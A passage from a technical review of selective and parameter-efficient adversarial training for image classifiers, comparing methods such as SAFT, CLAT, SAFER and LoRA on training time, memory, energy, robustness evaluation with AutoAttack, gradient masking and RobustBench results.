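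Freezing the earliest layers saves somewhat more, because the update's backward pass can stop at the first trainable layer. If only the last layer trains, the update takes about one unit instead of three, which cuts the total by 9%, from 23 to 21. In ordinary training, the same choice would save two thirds. Ordinary training could also run each image through the frozen layers once and reuse the stored result, but adversarial training can't, because the attack changes the image at every step.

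With CLAT and SAFER, the earliest trainable layer can be at any depth in the network. CLAT chose the first layer of DenseNet-121 at epochs 70, 80 and 90, so each update's backward pass still had to cover the whole network.

### Measured training times

Wang and colleagues measured the resources needed to train ViT-B on CIFAR-10 with a single RTX 4090 graphics card. One GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes.

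| Method | Time per step (seconds) | 40 epochs (hours) | Peak memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full adversarial training | 1.118 | 4.86 | 6.551 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 1.629 | 7.08 | 6.129 |
| SAFT | 1.114 | 4.84 | 5.582 |

SAFT saves no time because it still computes every weight gradient. Including the calibration epoch, which is not counted in its 40 epochs, would bring the total to about 4.96 hours, slightly more than full training. Wang and colleagues suggest selecting whole rows of a matrix or whole attention heads instead of scattered weights, so that the hardware could skip some of the work. By the count above, even a perfect version would save only about 4% with a ten-step attack.

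LoRA's training steps took 46% longer than those of full training, and Wang and colleagues do not explain why. Extra arithmetic cannot be the main reason. The LoRA modules hold 4.7 million weights, compared with 84.9 million in the matrices beside them, so each pass needs only about 5.5% more multiplications. LoRA also avoids computing nearly all of the gradients for the original weights. Together, these effects should add about 1% to the arithmetic in a training step that uses a ten-step attack.

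The likely reason is that each module adds several small operations. The graphics card has to start each one separately and move its results through memory, and rank-32 multiplications are too small to use the card fully. The modules are part of the network, so this delay recurs in every attack step. With ten attack steps and one update, they run forwards and backwards 11 times each.

Merging the modules into the original matrices during the attack could avoid most of the delay. The weights do not change until the update, so the merged network would produce the same adversarial examples. The modules would need to run separately only for the update. This would not work for FullLoRA's modules, which cannot be merged.

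LoRA can take longer than full training even in ordinary fine-tuning, without an attack. *Adaptive Layer Selection for Efficient Vision Transformer Fine-Tuning* (Devoto, Alvetreti and colleagues, 2024) reports that on CIFAR-100, LoRA needed 18% fewer operations than full training on the small transformer DeiT-S but took 32 minutes instead of 20. On the larger ViT-B, LoRA was faster, taking 32 minutes instead of 40. LoRA's delay may have mattered less there because larger matrices keep the graphics card busier.

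Choosing the layers takes almost no time in CLAT and SAFER. Scoring the layers of DenseNet-121 for CLAT took about three seconds every ten epochs, or 0.4% of training time, and scoring those of DeiT-Ti for SAFER took about 0.2%.

However, their training epochs are slightly slower than those of full training. A SAFER epoch took 298 seconds instead of 290, about 3% longer. The count above gives nearly the same increase. With 20 attack steps, full training takes 43 units. SAM adds another forward and backward pass, but SAFER computes few weight gradients, so its update takes about four units instead of three. The total is 44 units, or 2.3% more.

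A CLAT epoch took 69 seconds, compared with 67 for full training. CLAT's loss compares the features of a clean image with those of an attacked one, and processing both takes more computation than freezing weights saves. Gopal and colleagues report total training times of 112 minutes for CLAT and 132 for RiFT, but CLAT ran for 100 epochs and RiFT for 120. Full training for 100 epochs would also take 112 minutes.

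RiFT's final ten epochs reportedly took 56 seconds each. They train on clean images, so by the count above each should take less than nine seconds. The reported time may include tests of robust accuracy.

### How much memory does freezing save?

Training stores four main things:

- the weights
- one gradient for each trainable weight
- the optimizer's records, such as a running average of past gradients
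- the activations, which are intermediate results that the forward pass keeps for the backward pass

For *N* weights, *k* optimizer records per weight and a trainable share ρ, Wang and colleagues calculate that SAFT saves at least

$$4kN(1-\rho)\ \text{bytes}$$

because each record takes four bytes and only trainable weights need one. They trained ViT-B with an optimizer that keeps one record per weight, so the formula gives 4 × 1 × 85.2 million × 0.964 = 329 million bytes, or 0.31 GiB. The measured saving was 0.97 GiB, about three times as much.

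The formula gives a minimum saving because SAFT may briefly hold the gradients of all the weights. If the gradients of frozen weights have been freed before memory use peaks, SAFT saves another 0.31 GiB. That still leaves about 0.36 GiB unexplained, perhaps because full training makes temporary copies that SAFT avoids.

SAFT froze 96% of the weights but lowered peak memory by only 15%. In full training of ViT-B, the weights, gradients and optimizer state take only 0.95 GiB, about 15% of the peak. Most of the other 5.6 GiB is activations.

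LoRA saved only 0.42 GiB of memory. Not storing gradients and optimizer state for the original weights should save almost 0.6 GiB, even after counting what the new modules need. But the modules also produce their own activations, which take up memory. LoRA also has to store the layer's input, even though the original matrix is frozen, because the gradient of the matrix A depends on that input.

The split of memory between weights and activations depends on the model and the batch size. For *L* blocks of width *d*, the number of weights grows with *d*²*L*. Activation memory grows with *BTdL*, where *B* is the number of images in a batch and *T* the number of tokens per image. Doubling the width therefore quadruples the memory for weights, gradients and optimizer records but only doubles the memory for activations. In the ViT-B experiment, this would raise the first group's share of memory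 from 15% to about 25%. Also cutting the batch to a quarter of its size would raise that share to almost 60%.

The large batch in Wang and colleagues' experiment makes SAFT's saving a smaller share of total memory, but by their own formula, using only 65 tokens per image makes it a larger share. With the usual 196 patches, activations would take about three times as much memory, and SAFT's share would be smaller. Wang and colleagues cite both the batch size and the token count when they call their experiment the least favourable case for SAFT, but only the batch size supports that description.

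For larger models, they calculate the following memory for weights, gradients and optimizer records. The figures assume Adam, a common optimizer that keeps two records per weight:

| Model | Weights (millions) | Full training (GiB) | SAFT (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.2 | 1.27 | 0.66 |
| ViT-L | 304 | 4.53 | 2.35 |
| ViT-H | 632 | 9.42 | 4.88 |
| InternViT-6B | 5,900 | 87.92 | 45.56 |

SAFT's figures are about half those for full training. With the optimizer used in the ViT-B experiment, the savings would be half as large. Even with SAFT, the largest model would need almost twice the 24 GB available on an RTX 4090, before counting activations.

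Freezing whole layers can also reduce activation memory. The backward pass needs a matrix's stored input to compute its weight gradient, but needs only the matrix itself to pass the error signal further back. The input to a fully frozen matrix therefore does not need to be stored. SAFT does not get this saving because it computes the gradients of all the weights.

In ordinary fine-tuning, Devoto and colleagues reduced memory use from 13.0 GB to 7.1 GB by training three of ViT-B's 12 blocks instead of all of them. The saving would probably be smaller in adversarial training, because the attack's gradient has to reach the pixels. Frozen layers must therefore still store values for their attention, normalization and activation functions. The overhead analyses of CLAT and SAFER cover only time, so the two methods' memory savings are unknown.

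### Warm-up, calibration and re-selection

CLAT and SAFER can save memory only late in the run, after a warm-up that trains every weight. Their peak memory is therefore at least that of full adversarial training, and a graphics card too small for full training cannot run the warm-up. Someone with such a card would have to start from a network that others had already trained adversarially.

SAFT starts from a normally trained network, but its calibration epoch could need about as much memory as full training, because it stores a gradient and a running total of past gradients for every weight it might select. Full training with one optimizer record per weight needs the same space for its gradients and records. The measured peak of 5.582 GiB presumably applies only to the fine-tuning that follows calibration. Using a smaller batch during calibration, or keeping the totals in the computer's main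 memory, would avoid the problem.

When one original network serves many tasks, CLAT and SAFER also require storing a complete new network for each task, unless all the tasks share the same warm-up. Even with a shared warm-up, re-selecting layers makes the changed part of the network larger than the reported trainable share. In DenseNet-121, CLAT trained five layers at a time but selected nine different layers across epochs 70, 80 and 90.

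SAFT changes 3.1 million weights of ViT-B, and storing each new value with its position takes about 25 MB, compared with 341 MB for a full copy of the model. LoRA has more weights to store, 4.7 million, but they take only 19 MB because their positions don't have to be listed.

### Energy: measured and inferred

Nobody appears to have published measurements of the energy that selective adversarial training uses. Two papers report measurements for full adversarial training. *Towards Sustainable SecureML* (2024) covers small classifiers of handwritten digits, and *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) provides a much larger set of measurements.

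Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and repeatedly measured the power draw of their graphics cards. They estimated electricity use by multiplying the average power by the training time and the number of cards, then by 1.58 to allow for cooling and other data-centre needs. Electricity use was almost proportional to the number of operations. According to their fitted curves, doubling the computation would increase carbon emissions by 93% but the best AutoAttack accuracy by less than 1% in relative terms.

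This suggests that SAFT saves little energy, since it does about as many operations as full training. But the number of operations alone doesn't predict the energy use of LoRA, which took 46% longer with almost the same number. If the RTX 4090 had drawn its rated maximum of 450 watts throughout, it would have used 2.2 kilowatt-hours for full training or SAFT and 3.2 for LoRA. These are upper limits inferred from the training times, and the true difference could be smaller because a card draws less power when idle.

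Measurements from ordinary fine-tuning show that training fewer weights sometimes saves energy and sometimes does not:

- In *Energy- and Memory-Efficient PEFT Methods for Personalized On-Device SLMs on Consumer GPUs* (2026), fine-tuning the language model Qwen3-1.7B on one task took 366.1 watt-hours with all the weights and 210.0 with LoRA, a saving of 43%. LoRA was also slightly more accurate.
- In *EURO-5K* (2026), fine-tuning the much smaller BERT to find reporting duties in EU laws took between 65 and 76 watt-hours with either method. LoRA trained only 2.3% as many weights, but its modules lengthened training enough to cancel the saving.

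Even the saving on Qwen would probably not carry over to adversarial training, where weight gradients make up about 4% of the computation instead of a third.

### ALaST: cutting tokens as well as trainable layers

To reduce computation substantially, a method has to make the forward and backward passes smaller. Devoto and colleagues do this in ordinary fine-tuning with ALaST (adaptive layer selection fine-tuning), which selects the layers to train at each training step and sets how many tokens each layer processes.

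ALaST gives every layer a budget between 0 and 1, based on the class token, an extra token that gathers information from the whole image for the final decision. For layer *l* at training step *i*, it measures how much the layer changes this token and updates the budget *b*:

$$\Delta_l^i = \left(\mathrm{CLS}_l^i - \mathrm{CLS}_{l-1}^i\right)^2, \qquad b_l^{i+1} = b_l^i + \alpha\left(\Delta_l^{i+1} - \Delta_l^i\right)$$

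Here CLS is the class token and α sets how fast budgets change. A layer with a budget of 0.5 passes on the half of its tokens that the class token attends to most. At each step, ALaST also samples nine of the 12 layers to train, favouring those with high budgets, and freezes the other three.

All budgets start at 1, and Devoto and colleagues intend to give larger budgets to layers that contribute more. But because the formula adds up changes in contribution, a budget that hasn't reached one of its limits equals 1 plus α times the difference between the layer's current and initial contributions. Two layers with constant contributions, one high and one low, would therefore both keep a budget of 1.

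The table gives results for ViT-B on Food-101, a set of food photographs. Devoto and colleagues chose the three blocks in the second row by trying out different blocks beforehand:

| Method | Operations (10¹⁵) | Peak memory (GB) | Time (minutes) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 150 | 13.0 | 64 | 90 |
| Three chosen blocks | 120 | 7.1 | 39 | 90 |
| LoRA | 109 | 11.8 | 48 | 89 |
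| ALaST | 107 | 5.5 | 48 | 90 |

ALaST matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning with 29% fewer operations and less than half the memory. Training three fixed blocks was even faster, but the time in the table does not include finding them. On DeiT-S, ALaST cut operations by 52% and time from 33 minutes to 25 without losing accuracy.

Most of the reduction in operations probably comes from dropping tokens. Freezing three of 12 layers removes a quarter of the weight gradients, which saves about 8% of the operations in an ordinary training step, or about 17% if the frozen layers are the earliest.

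The difference would be greater in adversarial training, where using fewer tokens would reduce the computation in every attack step but freezing layers would affect only the update. AGAT shortens training by reducing the work in each attack step, and the smaller surrogate model of He, Lin and colleagues also reduces that work. ALaST has not been tested in adversarial training. Devoto and colleagues describe freezing layers as energy-efficient, but they measured operations, memory and time, not energy.

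### Free and Fast adversarial training

Reducing the computation needed to generate the attack can save far more than freezing weights. According to Gopal and colleagues, Shafahi and colleagues proposed Free adversarial training in 2019, and Wong and colleagues followed with Fast adversarial training in 2020. Both methods still update every weight.

Free adversarial training computes the gradients for the image and the weights in the same backward pass, then updates both. It repeats this several times on the same batch so that the perturbation can grow. Each repetition takes three units of computation, the same as an ordinary training step, because there is no separate attack. With correspondingly fewer epochs, the whole run takes about as much computation as ordinary training.

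Fast adversarial training keeps the attack separate but uses only one attack step, so it takes five units instead of 23, or 78% less. Another method, YOPO, keeps several attack steps but avoids most of their backward passes through the full network by using an approximation based on the first layer.

These savings can reduce robustness. Gopal and colleagues write that Free adversarial training was less robust and overfitted more, and that Fast adversarial training had similar weaknesses. GradAlign counters one-step training's tendency to overfit to its own attack, but it makes training take about three times as long. If that is relative to Fast adversarial training, the total would be about 15 units, still fewer than the 23 for training with a ten-step attack.

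Selective updates save memory, and they can be combined with attacks that use fewer steps to save computation. Freezing weights also saves a larger share of the computation when the attack has fewer steps. With one attack step, weight gradients take a fifth of the computation, so skipping nearly all of them would save almost 20%. Training only the last layer would save about 40%. CLAT also works with a one-step attack, but its published timings cover only the multi-step version.

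## Testing whether a partly tuned model is really robust

Lighter training is of little use if the model only looks robust. A good evaluation has to measure both how robust the model is and how much of that robustness comes from the choice of which weights to tune, rather than from the starting model or the training recipe.

### A sequence of attacks

An image should count as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack tried. Each step after the first can then only lower the measured accuracy:

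1. Fix the threat model: how large a change the attacker may make, how to measure it, and what the attacker knows.
2. Run PGD with more steps and several random starts until accuracy stops falling.
3. Run all four attacks in AutoAttack.
4. Try adversarial examples made against similar models, and run a gradient-free attack for longer than AutoAttack does.
5. Design an attack for the particular defence.

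PGD can stop improving well before it has found every adversarial example. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B, Wang and colleagues measured SAFT's accuracy at 44.41% after 20 PGD steps and 44.04% after 100, but AutoAttack lowered it to 41.61%. In other cases, PGD is still improving after 50 steps. For CLAT on WRN-34-10, Gopal and colleagues' figures imply that accuracy fell from 56.0% after 50 steps to 55.0% after 100, so a longer attack might have lowered it further.

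*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives a small example of AutoAttack lowering a model's accuracy further than ordinary PGD does. On 50 test images, a robust network had 58% accuracy under PGD. AutoAttack's first attack lowered this to 54%, and its second to 52%.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. *Initial Query*, a web page that reproduces the RobustBench leaderboard from about early 2024, includes two such cases. In one, researchers added a new block to an existing robust network. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 66.58% to 71.28%, but adding adversarial examples transferred from the original network lowered it to 64.20%, below where it started. In the other, extra runs of AutoAttack's component attacks, mostly the gradient-free Square Attack, cut accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. The first case is relevant to selective tuning because adversarial examples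 can be transferred from the starting network or a fully trained version. Wang and colleagues do not report a transfer test of this kind for SAFT.

The last step depends on the defence. If the defence adds tokens or modules, the attack has to use the complete model, including those additions, as Eskandar and colleagues showed for prompt tuning. CLAT penalizes changes to the features of selected layers, so an attacker could look for perturbations that mainly change the other layers' features. SAFT produces an ordinary network with no secret parts, so standard attacks are more informative.

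Croce and colleagues argue that robustness can usually be estimated without tailored attacks if the model meets three conditions: its gradients are generally nonzero, it has no randomness, and it doesn't run an optimization loop for each input. Networks tuned with SAFT, CLAT or LoRA should normally meet all three. Tailored attacks are still welcome on RobustBench, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate.

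### Signs of gradient masking

Most signs of gradient masking are cases where an attack with less information, or less freedom to search, beats one that should be stronger:

| Observation | Why it suggests gradient masking |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack does more damage than PGD | PGD can search more of the same region, so extra steps should help if the gradients are useful |
| Transferred examples do more damage than a direct attack | Only the direct attack uses the target's own gradients |
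| A gradient-free attack does more damage than PGD | PGD has the same access to the model's outputs and also has its gradients |
| Random changes fool the model where PGD fails | Adversarial examples exist within the budget, but the gradients did not lead to them |
| Accuracy stays above chance at a very large budget | At 128/255, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so no model can tell them apart |
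| Accuracy is much higher under PGD than under AutoAttack | Changing the loss, the step size or the search method finds examples that PGD missed |

SAFER's gap of about 18 points on some transformers is an example of the last sign. None of these signs proves masking, because a badly configured attack can produce them too. *Understanding Robustness of Parameter-Efficient Tuning for Image Classification* (Ruan, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested ViT-B tuned in five ways. On one of its three groups of datasets, a one-step attack lowered accuracy to 34–36%, while PGD lowered it only to 37–41%. This happened with every tuning method, including one that trains only the final classifier, so the tuning is unlikely to have caused masking. PGD was probably a weak attack here, because it took only five steps, each half the size of the budget.

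Gopal and colleagues used transferred examples to check CLAT for masking. In every pairing of four networks, transferred attacks did less damage than direct attacks of the same type. But transferred AutoAttack examples did more damage than direct PGD in 11 of the 12 pairings. For example, ResNet-18 had 55.37% accuracy under direct PGD and 47.01% on AutoAttack examples made against ResNet-50.

The same was true of all 12 pairings for plain adversarial training, so CLAT's training method is probably not the cause. The PGD results still overstate robustness. On these four networks, accuracy was about 10 to 13 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, with or without CLAT.

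### Attributing a gain to the selection

To find out where a gain comes from, one needs at least four measurements:

1. The starting model before adversarial tuning
2. The same model after full adversarial training
3. The same model after training a random selection of weights or layers
4. The same model after training the selection with the highest scores

The difference between the first two shows what adversarial training adds. Comparing full training with a random selection shows the effect of restricting the update, and comparing the random selection with the scored one shows the effect of the score. In SAFER's test on DeiT-Ti, for example, restricting the update added 0.3 points under AutoAttack, and the score added about five.

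The three trained models should have the same total number of epochs, including any warm-up, and the same optimizer, data augmentation and attack. The learning rate should be searched for separately for each model, with equal care, because a shared rate can put a random selection of weights at a large disadvantage. A method with its own loss, such as CLAT, should also be compared with full training that uses that loss. If the method chooses new layers every ten epochs, the random control should too.

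Full training also needs early stopping, with the stopping point chosen on images outside the test set. Wang and colleagues suggest that SAFT sometimes beats full training because it reduces robust overfitting, but they do not mention early stopping. Their schedule may have had a similar effect. Rice and colleagues saw robust accuracy peak just after the first learning-rate cut and then decline. Wang and colleagues made that cut at epoch 35 of 40, so full training had only about five epochs to overfit badly. Recording robust accuracy after every epoch of full training would show whether it did.

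Confirming a small gain takes several training runs. SAFT beat full training by 0.45 points under AutoAttack, but the sampling error of each model's accuracy on 10,000 images is about 0.5 points. Testing both models on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but different random seeds could still reverse the order. Gopal and colleagues ran each experiment at least ten times and reported the lowest robust accuracy, which is cautious but does not show how much the results varied.

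### Robustness inherited from pretraining

The tuning method should get no credit for any robustness the starting model already had. SAFT's starting networks had 0.00% accuracy under every attack that Wang and colleagues used, so all of their measurable robustness appeared during tuning. Pretraining may still have contributed, because Mo and colleagues found that normal pretraining added about 16 points to the robust accuracy that adversarial training later reached.

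Other methods start from a network already trained adversarially. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier groups who found that tuning a few weights of a robust pretrained model works better than adversarial training from scratch. One group, Hua and colleagues, developed robust linear initialization (RoLI), which first trains only the final classifier on attacked images, then starts further tuning from that classifier so that the model keeps more of its pretrained robustness.

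The difference between a partly tuned model and one trained from scratch reflects both the pretraining and the tuning method. Comparing the partly tuned model with one trained in full from the same robust pretrained model would separate the two effects. Another useful baseline is the robust model with only its classifier trained, since a new task usually needs a new classifier before accuracy can be measured at all.

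Xue and colleagues' own method addresses conflicts between clean and robust accuracy during training. At each step they compute one gradient from the clean images, g_c, and another from the attacked images, g_a. If the cosine of the angle between them is at most a chosen value γ, they update the weights with

$$g_* = g_a + c\,g_c$$

where *c* is just large enough to make the cosine between g_* and g_c equal γ. If the two gradients are perpendicular and equally long, and γ is 0.8, then *c* is about 1.33. If the gradients already agree more closely than γ, the update uses only the clean gradient. Xue and colleagues report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than with a fixed mixture of the two losses, both in training from scratch and in tuning a few weights. The method changes the direction of the update rather than the choice of weights, so it could be combined with a mask or with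 LoRA.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to robustness

Fine-tuning on clean images can also change a model's robustness. In an ICCV 2025 study, Li trained 231 models from a ViT-B pretrained on about 14 million images. For the adversarial tests, Li used seven tuning methods and five datasets, and ran a 15-step PGD attack every 50 training steps at first and less often later. The perturbation budget was only 1/255, because models trained without attacks have almost no robustness at 8/255.

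On Caltech256, a set of object photographs, robust accuracy rose to about 25% after some 400 training steps and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy climbed to around 90%. Testing only at the end of training would have missed the peak in robust accuracy. Li suggests that the model first adapts its pretrained features to the new task and later learns features that are predictive but fragile.

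To compare methods, Li plotted clean against robust accuracy throughout training and kept the points that no other point beat on both. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where a larger value means a better trade-off:

| Method | What it trains | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | CUB-200 (birds) | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | Bias terms | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
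| Adapter | Small added modules | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Compacter | A more compact kind of adapter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| LoRA | Low-rank changes to attention matrices | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| (IA)³ | Factors that rescale activations | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | The final classifier | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

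Li concludes that small changes such as BitFit's suit simple tasks, while updates around the attention layers suit complex ones. The table supports the claim about simple tasks well, but its support for the claim about complex tasks is weaker, because BitFit comes within 0.01 of Compacter on all three of the harder datasets. Adapter and Compacter place their modules in the same parts of the network but score 0.21 and 0.34 on Caltech256, so the form of the update must matter as well as its location.

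Li also argues theoretically that tuning more weights makes a model rely on weaker, more fragile features. The argument uses a toy model in which full fine-tuning doubles every weight of a linear classifier. Doubling every weight does not change any of the classifier's decisions, so full fine-tuning cannot have the effect that Li derives. Li mistakenly treats the second copy of each feature as new, independent evidence. The experiments do not depend on this argument.

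Ruan and colleagues studied ordinary fine-tuning on 19 small tasks, with 1,000 training images each and an attack budget of about 2.6/255. Averaged over all the tasks, linear probing had the lowest accuracy under direct PGD (22.95%) and LoRA the highest (32.03%). The paper still concludes that linear probing is more robust than four methods that add small modules or tokens, because its accuracy fell least under attack, but its accuracy was also lower before the attack. On tasks about the structure of a scene, PGD cut linear probing from 35.90% to 5.13% and LoRA from 55.10% to 18.93%. Linear probing lost fewer points but kept only a seventh of its accuracy, while LoRA kept a third.

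Adding trainable weights did not steadily raise or lower robustness. When Ruan and colleagues increased LoRA's rank from 4 to 64, accuracy under PGD rose from 30.76% to 33.55%, but it dipped to 29.31% at rank 16. Both studies used weak attacks and never trained the models on attacked images, so the rankings may not hold for adversarial training.

### Comparison with the RobustBench leaders

Most comparisons so far have been between a selective method and its own baseline. To give a sense of absolute robustness, the table sets SAFT beside several models from the RobustBench leaderboard, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Model sizes, where given, come from Gopal and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues.

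| Model | Weights (millions) | Extra data | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFT, ViT-B | 85.2 | ImageNet pretraining | 82.55 | 41.61 |
| WRN-34-10, 2018 | 46.2 | None | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| ResNet-18, 2022 | 11.2 | None | 85.71 | 52.48 |
| XCiT-L12 (a transformer), 2022 | – | Yes | 91.73 | 57.58 |
| WRN-34-20, 2024 | – | None | 86.10 | 58.09 |
| WRN-70-16, 2023 | 267 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25 | 70.69 |
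| WRN-94-16, 2024 | – | Synthetic images | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison reached 75.28%, nearly 34 points above SAFT. Much of that gap comes from larger networks and millions of extra training images, which SAFT did not use. But a ResNet-18 with about an eighth as many weights and no extra data also beats SAFT, by almost 11 points. The training recipe probably explains part of this smaller gap, since other groups reached 48% to 49% by fully training ViT-B.

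### CLAT's leaderboard rows

Gopal and colleagues also applied CLAT to leading models, but three citations in their AutoAttack table point to the wrong papers. The WRN-70-16 row, where accuracy rises from 66.1% to 68.43%, cites a 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner about attacks. That row's architecture and starting accuracy match a 2021 model by Gowal and colleagues, trained with 100 million synthetic images. The ResNet-50 row (49.25% to 51.64%) matches a model from the Robustness software library, and the WRN-34-10 row (57.3% to 59.98%) matches a model in *Data filtering for efficient adversarial training* (2024).

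If Gopal and colleagues copied the starting figures from the leaderboard, the comparison is uneven, because the leaderboard uses a budget of 8/255 and CLAT's tests used 7.65/255. Dividing each model's loss of accuracy by its budget gives a rough estimate that the smaller budget alone would add 1.0 to 1.7 points of accuracy. CLAT's reported gains on these rows are 2.3 to 2.7 points.

A larger problem affects CLAT's main result for WRN-70-16, a rise from 71.07% to 72.25% under PGD. The leaderboard lists the starting model with the same clean accuracy, 93.27%, but gives 71.07% as its accuracy under AutoAttack. CLAT's 72.25% comes from the weaker attack and the smaller budget, so the 1.2-point gain may not exist. The AutoAttack result for the same architecture, a rise from 54.32% to 57.64%, starts from a different model, trained with plain adversarial training, and does not have this problem.

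### Shifted data

A robust model should also withstand attacks on images that differ from its training data. Wang and colleagues tested this on the re-collected test set CIFAR-10.1, on part of CINIC-10, whose images come from ImageNet, and on three sets of images with heavy corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack and then under PGD-20, in percent:

| Test images | SAFT | LoRA | Full training |
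|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 70.00 / 28.20 | 66.50 / 27.10 | 72.80 / 25.05 |
| CINIC-10 | 59.05 / 24.30 | 56.77 / 23.32 | 60.62 / 22.54 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 68.29 / 27.86 | 65.50 / 26.79 | 69.58 / 25.21 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 43.77 / 12.49 | 41.80 / 11.43 | 43.81 / 11.37 |
| Corrupted TinyImageNet | 17.73 / 2.79 | 16.99 / 0.88 | 19.50 / 2.57 |

SAFT was the most accurate method under attack on all five test sets, but full training was always the most accurate without an attack. LoRA also beat full training under attack on the four CIFAR-related sets, though it had been less robust on the original test images. From the original CIFAR-10 test set to CIFAR-10.1, accuracy under PGD-20 fell by 18.6 points for full training, 16.2 for SAFT and 14.5 for LoRA. Testing a random mask with a tuned learning rate, and full training with early stopping, would help show whether the advantage comes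 simply from training fewer weights. Testing with AutoAttack would also help, because it roughly halved SAFT's lead on the original images.

Adversarial training itself reduced accuracy on corrupted images. Averaged over all corruption types and strengths on CIFAR-10, the normally pretrained ViT-B scored 86.81%, compared with 76.16% after full adversarial training, 73.98% after SAFT and 70.73% after LoRA. Relative to its accuracy on clean images, SAFT lost negligibly less than full training (10.38% against 10.45%), although Wang and colleagues emphasize this difference.

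Measuring a model's accuracy on shifted images is also no substitute for testing it with attacks. In Li's experiments, accuracy on unfamiliar styles of image, such as sketches and paintings, rose and then levelled off during fine-tuning, while robustness to attacks peaked and then fell.

### Attacks not used in training

Gopal and colleagues tested CLAT against two attacks that move pixels instead of making small changes to their colour values. StAdv shifts pixels slightly to distort the image, and Pixle rearranges them. On DenseNet-121, CLAT raised accuracy from 48.50% to 49.41% under StAdv and from 10.40% to 12.61% under Pixle. But a model can score 10% by guessing among the ten classes, so Pixle defeated both models almost completely.

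They also report a gain of 1.9 points against a PGD attack that limits the perturbation's L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared changes, to 0.03. That limit is probably wrong, because spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image it would change each colour value by only about 0.14/255, yet the attack cut the plainly trained DenseNet-121's accuracy from 80.05% to 61.79%. RobustBench uses a limit of 0.5 for this kind of attack, so repeating the test at 0.5 would give results comparable with those of other models.

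## Whole layers, matrices or single weights: how finely to select

Suppose we can train only a fixed number of weights. If we select whole layers, some of the weights we train will add little robustness. Selecting single weights should reduce this waste, because we can skip the unhelpful weights in every layer. It is less clear how much robust accuracy we lose by training unhelpful weights instead of useful ones, and no published experiment seems to measure this directly.

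### How much gradient does a selection capture?

Consider a network with three layers of four weights each, and a budget of four trainable weights. The table gives the size of each weight's adversarial gradient:

| Layer | Gradient sizes | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 1, 1, 1 | 12 |
| B | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 10 |
| C | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 8 |

Training layer A captures 12 of the network's gradient total of 30, or 40%. The four largest gradients in the network are 9, 6, 5 and 2, so training those four weights, wherever they are, captures 22, or 73%. Layer A also has four weights, but three of them have very small gradients.

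The loss initially falls at a rate proportional to the sum of the squared gradients. This sum is 84 for layer A and 146 for the scattered weights, so training the scattered weights initially reduces the loss about 1.7 times as fast. Training layer A with a learning rate 1.7 times as high would match that initial speed, if training stayed stable.

Captured gradient is only a proxy for the robustness gained. If a network's output depends only on the sum of two weights, both have the same gradient, but training either one can achieve as much as training both. Gradients also change during training, as the drift in SAFT's mask shows. They are computed from the loss on training images, so they don't reflect robust overfitting. Full training captures the entire gradient, yet in Wang and colleagues' experiments it gave slightly lower robustness under AutoAttack than SAFT with a 7% mask.

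### The case for single weights

In ViT-B, the top 5% of weights account for 67.7% of the adversarial gradient, and the bottom half for almost none. The same number of weights would fill about seven of the network's attention matrices. For those seven matrices to capture that 67.7%, as SAFT does, their weights would need gradients about 40 times as large, on average, as the weights elsewhere, which is possible only if the large gradients cluster in a few matrices.

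Zeroing out weights also suggests that only a few of them are important. In the fully trained ViT-B, zeroing the top 10% reduced robust accuracy no more than zeroing the top 5%, although zeroing the top 5% had already left little to lose.

The best evidence for fine selection is that SAFT with a 1% mask came within 0.4 points of full training under AutoAttack. But SAFT lost only 0.8 points when its mask was cut from 5% to 1%, so a 5% mask in which four fifths of the weights were useless might score no more than 0.8 points below SAFT's 5% mask, provided the remaining fifth were as useful as SAFT's top 1%.

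Whole layers might not meet that condition. The feed-forward part of one ViT-B block holds 5.6% of the weights in the blocks. If the top 1% of weights were spread evenly, this part would contain only 5.6% of them. If they were concentrated in a few layers, selecting those layers would capture them along with far fewer other weights.

Wang and colleagues do not report where the selected weights lie, in the paper or its appendices, and they do not compare SAFT with training whole layers. Counting the selected weights in each matrix would be easy and need no further training. CAAT also uses such counts to choose matrices.

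### The case for whole layers

Ranking layers takes less computation. CLAT and SAFER score them on a single batch, while SAFT attacks the whole training set for an epoch, although a few hundred images might be enough.

A layer's score also combines information from many weights, so it is less noisy than a single weight's score. But CLAT's critical layers still changed during training, so one selection may not suit the whole run.

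Choosing new layers during training is simple. SAFT could also update its mask without extra passes, because it already computes every weight's gradient at each step. But keeping a running total for each of the 84.9 million weights in ViT-B's blocks would take about 0.32 GiB, a third of the memory SAFT saves.

Whole layers are also easier to implement. Training software can usually freeze a layer with a single setting, and standard optimizers then store no state for it. A scattered mask needs custom code to save the same memory, because standard optimizers store state for whole matrices.

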